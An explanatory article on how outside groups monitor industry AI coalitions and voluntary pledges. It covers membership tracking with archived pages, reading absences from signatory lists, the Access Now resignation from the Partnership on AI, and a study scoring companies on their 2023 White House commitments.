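# Civil-society monitoring of industry AI coalitions and self-governance bodies

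## Industry AI coalitions and the outside groups that watch them

Companies that compete to build artificial intelligence (AI) also work together. They set up joint safety forums, sign shared pledges and fund common lobbying groups, and in 2026 three of them were planning a body to set safety standards for their own industry. An industry coalition is any standing body or joint pledge through which competing AI companies act together. Nonprofits, university researchers and journalists follow these coalitions from outside. They record who belongs, what the members promised, whether they kept their promises, and what they ask of governments. A monitor is an outside group that does this, and a tracker is a public page or dataset that a monitor keeps up to date.

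Most coalition commitments are voluntary: companies make them publicly, but the commitments themselves carry no legal penalty for breaking them. A company that signs one is called a signatory. If no regulator checks whether a signatory keeps its promise, a monitor's record may be the only account that the signatory did not write.

### Between company rules and public law

Self-regulation means that an industry writes, monitors or enforces its own rules, with or without government supervision. *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study of consumer markets by the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), applies the term to groups of firms that agree to follow rules or principles they have chosen. Membership is often voluntary, but a law can require it. The group may write the rules, check compliance and punish breaches alone, or share those jobs with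 a government. The OECD calls the shared version co-regulation and places it on a continuum between self-regulation and government regulation.

A company's private rules lie at one end of that scale. In AI these are usually safety frameworks, published policies on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company writes its own framework and can change it alone. Rules that several firms agree on come next. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models once they are in use, describes such rules as enforced through reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. The paper also counts single-company frameworks as self-regulation, though they would not qualify under the OECD's definition because no group agreed to them. The difference matters to a monitor because a company that drops a joint rule is also letting down the rivals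 who kept it.

Self-regulation can also take the form of a private body that enforces rules under government supervision. In the United States, brokerage firms must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. The European Union's AI Act is a less obvious example of how a statute can include a good deal of self-regulation. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act relies on technical standards and codes of practice to turn its broad requirements into concrete duties, and industry has a substantial role in shaping both.

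At the far end from self-governance, a government writes the rules and enforces them. In 2025, California passed a law on frontier models, those at or near the most capable of their time. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that how the state carries out the law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals in Congress by December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

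The OECD lists reputation and the wish for a common standard among the motives for industry self-regulation, and observes that firms have often started such schemes in response to a threat of government regulation. It also lists drawbacks: founders may weaken the rules to win agreement, members may gradually stop complying when nobody checks, a few large firms may run the scheme in their own favour, and firms that stay out may benefit from lighter regulation without sharing the burden. The OECD says success depends on how strong the commitments are, how much of the industry they cover, how far members keep them, and what happens to members that do not.

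That list is better as a guide to what to look for than as evidence of how often self-regulation works. The OECD drew on 23 case studies from governments, businesses and civil society, most of them without independent evaluation, and left out areas where self-regulation had not been effective.

### What AI companies form together

AI companies' joint bodies do quite different jobs, and it helps to sort them by function before looking at any one of them closely.

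- **Safety forums** pool technical work on the risks of advanced models, as the Frontier Model Forum has done since 2023.
- **Mixed bodies** seat companies beside nonprofits, universities and media organisations; the Partnership on AI, which dates from 2016, is the best-known.
- **Government-brokered pledges** put many companies' names to one text, as when the White House secured commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, the first of several such texts that *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists.
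- **Proposed standards bodies** would write common rules for the companies building the most advanced models, and OpenAI has confirmed, in Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), that it is planning one with two rivals on the model of FINRA.
- **Trade associations** represent companies' shared interests, including to government; BSA, also known as the Software Alliance, does this for software firms.
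- **Election-spending groups** try to change who makes the law, as does Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must name its donors).

The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which has 305 member organisations, promotes open standards for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Much of this work concerns whether different makers' software can connect, rather than whether a powerful model is safe to release. New bodies are still forming. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reported another in July 2026.

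Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. In their founding statement (Anthropic, 2023), the companies gave the Forum four objectives: to advance safety research, to identify best practices, to share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies, and to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. By September 2024, only the first three remained on the Forum's "about" page. Member companies fund the Forum through fees and have representatives on its operating board. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) nonprofit, the US tax category for business leagues, and says it does not lobby.

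On the day of the launch, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, disputed that description, calling the Forum a trade organisation and suggesting it might be the first true AI lobby. The two accounts overlap, since trade associations commonly use the same tax category and the founders did intend to work with policymakers. But US disclosure law defines lobbying more narrowly than everyday speech does, so a body can brief officials on safety testing, and influence them, without meeting the legal definition. A monitor can check the Forum's claim against official lobbying records, but finding no lobbying there would not settle whether the Forum is a lobby in Confino's broader sense.

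The Partnership on AI also began as a company project. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, announced it on 28 September 2016 together with Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Suleyman (2016) wrote in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* that the aim was a forum for open discussion that would improve public understanding of AI and develop best practices on its ethical problems. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2016), the founders added that the Partnership did "not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". Six nonprofit board members joined in 2017, and the Partnership has been a mixed body since then, according to Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

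Companies supplied 53% of the Partnership on AI's revenue and philanthropy 47%, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). Its partners include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms. The Partnership describes itself as neither a trade group nor an advocacy organisation, though its stated work includes informing public policy.

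Many companies belong to more than one coalition. The table shows which of four bodies or pledges six of these companies have joined. The third column uses the partner list in the Partnership's 2025 report. The fourth shows who signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a White House pledge of September 2026, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

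| Company | Founded the Frontier Model Forum | Partner of the Partnership on AI | Signed the Joint Commitment | Planning the standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Meta | no | yes | yes | no |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | no | no |
| Nvidia | no | no | yes | no |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Some of the overlap comes from the pledges themselves. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies promised to establish or join a forum for shared safety standards, so joining the Frontier Model Forum could count as keeping that promise. But companies join several bodies mainly because each serves a different purpose. Engineers can compare testing methods in a safety forum. A joint pledge earns goodwill from the government that asked for it. A trade association can oppose a bill on behalf of a whole sector,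 so no single member has to object in its own name.

A company may therefore take different positions in different settings without necessarily being hypocritical. It can sincerely favour a safety standard that it helps to write and oppose a statute with a similar aim, because the statute brings fines or because the company thinks legislators will get the details wrong. A trade association's position is also a compromise among members, some of whom build no frontier models. But if companies often regulate themselves to forestall a law, as the OECD found, a pledge and a lobbying campaign may be parts of the same strategy, and someone has to compare them to find out.

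Donations by AI company executives can be difficult to attribute. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and that it aimed to discourage AI regulation. OpenAI signed the Joint Commitment, but the report does not show that the company also funded opponents of safety, because it names Brockman, not OpenAI, as a donor. A careful record therefore lists his contribution under his name alone, even though readers may reasonably wonder about the connection.

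### Who keeps watch

Campaign groups gather evidence to support a particular outcome they want. One is the Midas Project, a US nonprofit that presses AI companies to keep their safety promises. Lobbying watchdogs start from official records and cover other industries as well as AI. OpenSecrets compiles US lobbying and campaign-finance data, and Corporate Europe Observatory tracks business influence on the European Union's institutions. Safety-focused groups grade companies on how they handle the risks of advanced models, as the Future of Life Institute does in its AI Safety Index.

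Academic teams also score companies, and they usually disclose more of their method. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* compares companies' public actions with the promises they made in 2023. Such work depends on a rubric, a full set of indicators with the rules for scoring them. An indicator is a narrow question that a scorer can answer from evidence, such as whether a company has published a way for outsiders to report flaws in its models.

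Reporters can uncover what companies have not published, but several articles may rest on the same sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited people familiar with the matter in reporting that the three companies meant to set up a standards body without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed that report, so a monitor who treats the two articles as independent confirmations counts the same unnamed people twice. OpenAI's public statement that it was working with the other two companies is separate evidence of the collaboration, but not of the plan to proceed without government oversight.

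These types overlap. The Future of Life Institute grades companies and campaigns for stricter rules, and it is listed as a partner of the Partnership on AI alongside several of those companies. Few monitors have any formal standing in the schemes they watch. This is common in other industries too. The OECD found that consumer organisations and other civil society groups played only a minor part in monitoring and enforcement in its 23 cases.

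### Watching, auditing and testing

A monitor works from outside, using published policies, official filings, press reports and occasional leaks. An auditor is allowed, by contract or by law, to read internal documents, question staff and inspect systems, and then gives an opinion on whether the company meets a stated standard. A model tester gives a model tasks or questions and measures how it responds, which reveals something about the model but little about the company's procedures.

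Suppose a company promises to protect its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a model, from theft. A monitor can find out whether the company has published a security policy and whether anyone has reported a breach. An auditor can check who has access to the files and whether the security controls work. Someone testing the model would learn nothing about how well the weights are protected.

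People often use "audit" and "evaluation" interchangeably, but the choice of term can change what a company has to do. In December 2026 the White House task force behind the Joint Commitment set a deadline of 31 December. Hashim and colleagues describe the requirement as hiring external safety auditors. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes it as establishing partnerships for third-party evaluation. If "evaluation" here means testing models, a company could satisfy the second description without giving an auditor access. A monitor would need the exact wording of the requirement before recording that any company had met the deadline.

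Outsiders can sometimes check conduct as well as paperwork. In 2012, British payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans, adopted industry standards. The OECD recounts that the government surveyed their customers the following year and found that the lenders were not fully keeping to the standards. The survey worked because borrowers could see how lenders treated them, whereas a chatbot's users cannot see its maker's security or internal testing. In some cases, outside groups cannot check compliance because they are not allowed to read the rules. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release, and that only companies that chose to take part would know the details.

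### From a web page to a record

Monitors record a coalition's membership, exclusions, commitments and lobbying. Membership and exclusions together show how much of the industry the coalition covers and whom its terms keep out. An entry rule can matter as much as a list of names. In September 2024, for example, the Frontier Model Forum required member firms to commit to at least three years of financial support, which is easier for Google than for a start-up. Monitors record companies' commitments along with any evidence that the companies kept them. The basic document for tracking lobbying is the lobbying disclosure, an official filing that identifies who received money to influence government, from whom and on what subject.

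Monitors then collect a source, preserve it, code it, compare it over time, and publish. They go to the original pledge or filing where possible, since a news summary may drop a condition. They save a dated copy because organisations revise their pages, including their own histories. For example, Suleyman's announcement of the Partnership on AI did not mention Apple, but a later version of the Partnership's own history counts Apple among the six companies whose researchers led its creation. Anyone who had only the later page would get the founders wrong, or at least would not know that the two accounts differ.

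Coding a source means turning its text into entries under a fixed rule, which has to cover inconsistent counts and missing information. In October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation announced 60 new members for the quarter, but the same announcement gives 7 new gold members, 33 silver and 18 associate, which makes 58. There may be an innocent reason for the gap, and a coder should record both figures instead of choosing one. LaCasse names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as examples of the companies behind the Dumfries House Principles, a pledge that followed a meeting with King Charles III. A coder can enter "yes" for those five but should enter "unknown" for Meta, because nobody has presented the five names as a complete list.

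Saved copies of web pages let monitors track how a coalition's statements change. In July 2023 the Frontier Model Forum's founders promised to set up an advisory board within months, with members from a diversity of backgrounds. In September 2024 the Forum still said that a global advisory board, with leaders from academia and civil society, "will" inform its work. That sentence is missing from the September 2026 version of the page. A monitor who publishes this finding should give the dates and link to the copies, so that the Forum or anyone else can dispute it. The monitor should claim only that the Forum stopped mentioning the board on that page at some point in those two years, since the copies don't show whether the board ever met or whether the members abolished it. The next step is to write to the Forum and ask.

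## Recording who joins, who is left out and who leaves

Dated copies can also show who belongs to a coalition. Current members are easy to record because coalitions advertise the companies that join. Coalitions have less reason to publicise the companies that leave, and almost none to name those they turned away. A monitor who copies only the current list will therefore miss most of the companies that left or were turned away.

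### What each source proves

Monitors usually start with the coalition's own member page. A dated copy proves that the coalition counted a company as a member on that day, but not when the company joined or whether it pays its fees and comes to meetings. Announcements give a date, but their writers want the coalition to look as if it is growing, so the membership numbers in them need checking.

EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026) checked the two counts of new members, 60 and 58, in the Agentic AI Foundation's October announcement. The count of 58 matches the rise from 247 members, the previous total published in August, to 305. The count of 60 could also be right if two organisations left in the meantime and 58 is the net increase. The Foundation did not explain the difference, and only a name-by-name comparison of the full August and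 October lists would show whether any members left.

A coalition's bylaws can show who may join, who votes and how the coalition can expel a member, though practice may differ from the rules. Tax filings give indirect evidence of membership. Most US nonprofits file a public annual return, Form 990, which names the directors and gives total income but doesn't list member companies. The directors' names are still a clue for a body like the Frontier Model Forum, whose board consists of members' representatives. If the only director from one company drops off the return, a monitor has a reason to check whether that company is still a member. Returns appear many months after the year they cover, so they are better for checking old entries than for spotting a recent exit.

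Web archives fill many of the gaps in membership records. The best known is the Wayback Machine, run by the nonprofit Internet Archive. It visits public web pages and stores copies with the date and time of each visit, and anyone can ask it to save a page. The coalition does not control these copies, and readers can open them without having to trust a monitor's screenshot. But the visits are irregular, so the archive can miss a name that appeared and vanished between two of them. It may also combine text from one day with images from another, because some pages load in pieces. For an important page, it is safest to save a private copy on the day of the announcement and ask the archive to save one too.

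Governments also keep archives. The US National Archives preserves past administrations' websites. A banner on one archived page, the White House's 2017 *Joint Statement* with Canada's prime minister, describes the page as "frozen in time" and warns that some links may not work. The archived Biden White House site holds the official text for the eight companies that signed voluntary commitments in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, 2023).

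Copies made by third parties need more caution. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, holds the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), with the names of 16 organisations. AGORA's copy was collected on 22 September 2024 and reformatted, and it carries a warning that the original may have changed since. It is good evidence that those 16 had signed by that date, but it cannot show whether others signed later.

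To detect when a coalition has removed a member from its list without announcing it, a monitor needs complete copies of the list from two dates. The monitor standardises the spelling of the names and looks for any that appear only in the older copy. A missing company may have left, but it may also have merged or changed its name, or part of the list may have moved to another page. Copies from between the two dates can narrow down when the name disappeared. The monitor then checks whether the company's website still mentions the coalition, and writes to both the company and the coalition. Until one of them answers, the entry should read "last seen" with a date, not "left".

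### The Frontier Model Forum's list

The Frontier Model Forum is a good test of this procedure. In May 2024, its website listed only its four founding companies as members. By June 2025, its *Membership* page listed six: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta therefore joined at some point in the roughly thirteen months between the two copies. A dated announcement could narrow that to a day, which would help anyone comparing how the two companies behaved before and after they joined.

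The Frontier Model Forum's membership in late 2026 is harder to establish. The text of its homepage, as stored on 22 November 2026, lists only Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta may have left, or their logos may have lacked written labels. Many websites show their members as a row of logos, and a text copy keeps a company's name only if its logo has a label. Neither the Forum nor either company appears to have announced a departure.

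Four companies are therefore confirmed as Forum members at the end of 2026. Amazon and Meta were last seen as members in June 2025, and their membership is now unconfirmed. A screenshot of the page as visitors see it would probably settle the question in a minute. The check is worth making because a mistaken headline saying that Meta had quietly left a safety forum would reach far more people than the correction.

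### Which entry rules an outsider can check

The June 2025 page also lists the requirements for joining. A company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, that it has a record of working on safety, and that it will contribute to the Forum.

Outsiders can partly check whether a member meets the Frontier Model Forum's capability standard. For membership purposes, the Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary performance benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. An outsider could attempt it with published scores, but would have to guess which benchmarks count and how many a model must lead on. The standard also rises every year, so a member that stopped improving could fall below it, and the published criteria contain no rule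 for testing members again.

The page is also inconsistent about whether a company must both develop and deploy frontier systems. Its introduction uses "and", but the criterion uses "or". Under the criterion, a cloud company that runs other firms' models for its customers could qualify without building a frontier model of its own.

The safety record has three parts. First, a member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. Anyone can check this because both must be public. Second, a member must give evidence of a review process that could delay or suspend a model's release. Outsiders may find a promise of such a process in a company's safety framework, but they are unlikely to see it used unless the company explains why a release was late. The third part is support for safety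 research, which outsiders can partly check because outside evaluators publish reports and academics usually name their funders.

Outsiders can see very little of what each member contributes. Members commit to attending the Forum's workshops and to paying for its work for at least three years. Outsiders don't have the attendance records, and a tax return would show the Forum's income for the year but not which member had fallen behind on payments.

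Outsiders can fully verify only one criterion, which a company can meet by publishing a document. The Forum may still examine applicants rigorously in private, but a monitor cannot cite membership as proof that a company has a working review process. Membership shows at most that the Forum accepted whatever evidence the company gave, and competitors on the Forum's board may have had a say in that decision.

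### Six lists side by side

To see which companies take part in self-regulation more generally, a monitor has to combine lists, and must first check whether pledges with different names are the same one. The White House pledge of September 2026, for example, has two names. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Both describe the same six signatories and the same plan for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. A tracker that filed pledges by title would count this one twice and overstate its signatories' participation in self-regulation.

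The table below covers every company on at least two of six lists. The six are the lists already mentioned, the seven companies that signed the first White House commitments in July 2023, and the signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Paris Call is a declaration that came out of a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names the ten companies that signed it. In the table, "no" means only that the company is not on that list.

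| Company | Forum, June 2025 | White House, 2023 | Seoul, copy of September 2024 | Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 | Planning the standards authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cohere | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| IBM | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
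| Inflection AI | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Meta | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Mistral AI | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Nvidia | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| xAI | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |

The last column is the weakest because it records a plan. The body had not launched when Stan reported in September that its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The on-the-record evidence is OpenAI's statement. According to Digital Journal, the idea came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

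Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear on all six lists. The table leaves out another 15 companies because each appears on only one. Amazon and Microsoft were on the Forum's list in June 2025 but are missing from the Joint Commitment. Nvidia and xAI signed the Joint Commitment but do not appear on the Forum's list. Counting only Forum members as companies that accept self-regulation would leave out a third of the signatories of the 2026 White House pledge.

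The early pledges share more signatories than the recent ones. All seven companies from July 2023 also appear on the Seoul list, as do two of the eight that signed in September 2023. In 2026, Google and Meta signed in Washington but not in Paris, Microsoft and Cohere signed in Paris but not in Washington, and Amazon, IBM and Inflection AI are on none of that year's three lists. Monitors would need to know why each name is missing before concluding that companies are losing interest in joint promises or choosing sides between governments.

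### Reading an absence

A company can be missing from the list because it refused to sign, did not qualify, was not invited, or has not been asked yet. The list does not show which reason applies, though each has very different implications for how the company regards self-regulation.

To record a refusal, a monitor needs evidence that the company was invited and declined, ideally from the company itself. To record a company as ineligible, the monitor needs a written entry rule that the company clearly fails to meet. A guest list, or a list of the people who received a draft, can show who was never invited. "Not yet asked" is plausible when a coalition is new or its organisers have said that more companies will follow. A company may also be missing because it had only just launched. xAI, which is not on the first White House list, launched publicly in July 2023, the same month that list came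 out.

Microsoft is absent from the Joint Commitment, but Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House lunch on 29 September where the other companies' leaders agreed to the text. Such evidence can rule out the simplest explanation for Microsoft's absence, that it was not in the room.

Ineligibility does not explain it well either. The text addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models, and giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes a May 2026 agreement under which Microsoft would give the government early versions of its models to test, so the government evidently thought them worth examining. Nvidia signed even though it is better known for its chips than for its models.

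Microsoft does sign pledges, including this administration's. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon both signed a promise in March 2026 that new data centres would not raise household electricity prices. An energy promise is weak evidence about safety promises, but Microsoft also signed the Paris Call, which is about safety, six weeks after the lunch.

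The remaining explanations are narrower. Microsoft may have objected to something in this text or to the way it came about, it may have wanted more time for its lawyers, or it may never have received the draft. According to Stan, who was relaying reports by Semafor and Politico, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the text and sent it round before the lunch, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. A copy of the email showing its recipients would be more useful to a monitor than inferences from the list. Without that copy, the right entry is "attended, did not sign, reason unknown".

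Amazon is a harder case to judge, though news reports group the two companies together. Jeff Bezos was at the lunch, but he stepped down as Amazon's chief executive in 2021 and has other business interests, so his presence is weaker evidence that anyone presented the text to Amazon as a company. Amazon is also missing from the Paris Call. Two absences in six weeks make a deliberate choice somewhat more likely than one would, but a monitor should not record them as refusals without evidence that Amazon was invited to sign.

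A company missing from a press account of a meeting may still have attended. In August 2026 the White House met AI companies to discuss a private framework for vetting models. Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), relying on unnamed sources, listed Microsoft among those present but did not mention Google. The later *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) named Google and left Microsoft out. The two accounts do not conflict, because each gave examples and added that other companies were there. But a coder who entered "absent" for every company missing from either article would get at least one of them wrong.

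### Who the entry rules keep out

Some absences follow from a coalition's design. The Forum admits only "member firms", so nonprofits and universities cannot join. The Joint Commitment is likewise an agreement between companies and a president. In Paris, research groups could sign the declaration as supporters, and LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation, did so. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, instead criticised the declaration from outside as too weak.

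Civil society may also enter a coalition through individuals. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese-language account of the report by The Information, lists people under consideration for posts at the proposed standards authority. One possible scientific adviser is Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that researches AI systems. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list. If Barnes took such a post, the authority would gain her expertise, but METR would not gain a vote on its standards. A monitor should record people and organisations in separate columns so that an adviser's former employer is not mistaken for a member.

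Size as well as cost can keep smaller firms out. Even a start-up that could afford the Forum's fees might be unable to train the kind of model membership requires, one that beats everything widely deployed a year earlier. Secrecy is another barrier. Nolan found that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the White House's decision to keep its August framework private. Companies outside the Joint Commitment can read its text and copy its controls, but those outside a private framework may have to guess what their larger rivals have agreed to.

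Other coalitions let in almost everyone. The Open Secure AI Alliance had more than 120 members by August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The Alliance does not necessarily cover twenty times as much of the industry as a six-member Forum. If the aim is to govern the most capable models, a handful of companies may account for most of them and a hundred software firms for none. To measure coverage, a monitor needs a denominator, such as the number of companies that had released a frontier model by a given date, and has to explain how it chose it.

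The position of open-model developers, who let anyone download their models' weights, is less settled. 李 reports that the planned authority did not expect to include Meta or many open-model developers in its first round of evaluations, though its standards could reach them later if their models became capable enough. The authority had not decided how membership would work. Some people in the industry feared that it would become a barrier to entry and leave open-model developers with little part in writing the standards. The fear is reasonable, since rules written by companies that keep their weights private may suit those companies best. But a developer left out of the first round also avoids the cost of the tests, so being left out is not always a disadvantage, at least at first. For now, Meta's "no" in the last column of the table is at least as likely to mean that it has not yet been asked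 as that it has been excluded.

Where a company is based seems to matter a great deal, and the lists tend to reflect which government convened them. All six signatories of the Joint Commitment are American, as are all six companies on the Forum's 2025 list. The White House's 15 signatories of 2023 included two foreign companies, Cohere from Canada and Stability from Britain. At Seoul, seven of the 16 were based outside the United States, two of them in South Korea. In Paris, six of the ten were based outside the United States, four of them in Europe.

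This pattern is the best reason to think that a foreign company missing from a list was most likely not invited. The French company Mistral signed at Seoul and in Paris, so its absence from the two White House lists is little evidence that it objects to pledges. Chinese companies are the largest gap. Zhipu.ai, which signed at Seoul, is the only one on any of the six lists, and no Chinese company appears on a list from 2026. A coalition can include every leading American developer and still leave out competitors whose models people use around the world.

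### Access Now leaves the Partnership on AI

Companies usually leave coalitions quietly, if they leave at all. Civil-society groups have more reason to announce their departure, because a public resignation may be their last chance to influence the body. In October 2020 the international digital rights organisation Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI and published its resignation letter.

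Access Now gave several reasons. It had found an increasingly small role for civil society within the Partnership. It also said that the Partnership had not changed its member companies' attitude or led them to consult civil society systematically. It disagreed with the Partnership's approach to ethics and risk assessment, and wanted an outright ban on technologies it considered incompatible with human rights, such as facial recognition and other biometric tools that allow mass surveillance.

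The last reason differs in kind from the others because a group that wants to ban a technology will have trouble in any body that works by agreement with technology companies, however fairly that body treats its nonprofit members. The Partnership could have given Access Now more seats and more time to speak without getting any closer to a ban. An outsider could investigate the complaints about influence. A monitor might collect the nonprofit partners' recommendations, check which ones the Partnership adopted, and look for member companies that changed a product or policy as a result. This record would take a lot of work to build, and some of the evidence would be in private minutes. But it would test the complaints, which a resignation letter alone cannot do because it gives only the departing member's account.

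The Partnership has since grown, from more than 90 member organisations at the start of 2020 to a reported 126 partners in 16 countries in 2024. This growth does not address Access Now's complaint, which was about influence rather than numbers. The totals also don't show what share of partners are civil-society organisations. To work that out, a monitor would have to categorise every name on the full 2020 and 2024 partner lists, using the same categories for both years.

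The choice of categories can determine whether a board looks balanced, as the Partnership's shows. In December 2025 it had 17 directors. At least seven worked for companies (Amazon, Apple, Capital One, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and the one from Apple was the chair. Nine came from elsewhere, including two universities, the BBC, the Ford Foundation and the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Civil society held just over half of the seats if the term covers everyone outside the companies, but arguably only one, the American Civil Liberties Union's, if it covers only rights organisations like Access Now.

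Organisations stay in a coalition for many reasons, including the chance to hear what companies are planning, and they can stay while agreeing with much of a critic's letter. The American Civil Liberties Union's continued presence therefore does not show that Access Now was wrong. To find out whether it was, a monitor would have to ask the groups that stayed as well as the one that left.

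## Turning a pledge into a test that a company can pass or fail

Once a monitor knows which companies signed a pledge, the next step is to find out whether they kept it. The wording of pledges rarely makes this easy. For example, a monitor can't judge whether a company is "advancing privacy" without first deciding what would count as an advance.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the fullest worked example. In it, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, of Brown, Harvard and Stanford universities, scored every company that signed the commitments the White House secured in 2023. They published each score with a reason, so others can check their work and see how the results change under different rules.

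### Eight promises, thirty questions

Apple joined the 15 original signatories in July 2024. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. The Biden administration promised in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* to pursue bipartisan legislation. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place.

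Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators and tied each indicator to a passage in the pledge. The table shows the number of indicators for each commitment and the 16 companies' average scores.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack models before release to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
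| Protect model weights from theft | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and cannot do | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The researchers could draw several indicators from a single sentence. In the seventh commitment, companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children. The researchers turned this commitment into four questions and wrote criteria for each. To pass on trust and safety, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee, but the scorers found no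 mention of a trust and safety team and gave it a zero.

The scorers gave each of the 16 companies a one or a zero on each of 30 indicators, for a total of 480 judgements. A company's overall score is its number of ones divided by 30. OpenAI had 25 ones, for a score of 83.3%.

Narrow yes-or-no questions depend less on the scorer's judgment than a grade out of ten would, but they give no credit for partial effort. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero for them because it had not shown that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security.

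### Finding the evidence and settling disagreements

The scorers accepted only what a company had itself published by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly because they thought it fairer to let a company control its own score by deciding what to publish.

The researchers first collected each company's main documents, such as safety frameworks, technical reports and product policies. They then used a script to put a standard question to Perplexity, a search service built on a language model, for every pair of company and indicator. They asked what the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit the indicator, and requested links. They read the linked pages themselves and used the tool to supplement their manual search. They acknowledge that the collection is incomplete, because companies take down old documents or bury important ones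 several layers deep in their websites.

Some indicators concern a particular model, so the researchers chose one flagship per company, such as OpenAI's o1 and Microsoft's Phi-4. The pledge may not cover every one of these models. The July 2023 version covers only models more powerful than the industry's best at that time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version covers models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company that signed in July could therefore argue that the pledge never covered a modest flagship.

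Two of the four authors scored all 480 pairs separately, each giving a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%. All four then discussed the other 117 and settled on a final score for each.

That agreement rate is less impressive than it looks. The final scores contain slightly more ones than zeros, and two people assigning ones at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The scorers therefore got roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement, assuming each scorer's first-round scores had the same share of ones as the final set. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording in the commitments. They also refined the criteria as disputes came up, which makes the rules clearer but means they wrote some of them after seeing the evidence.

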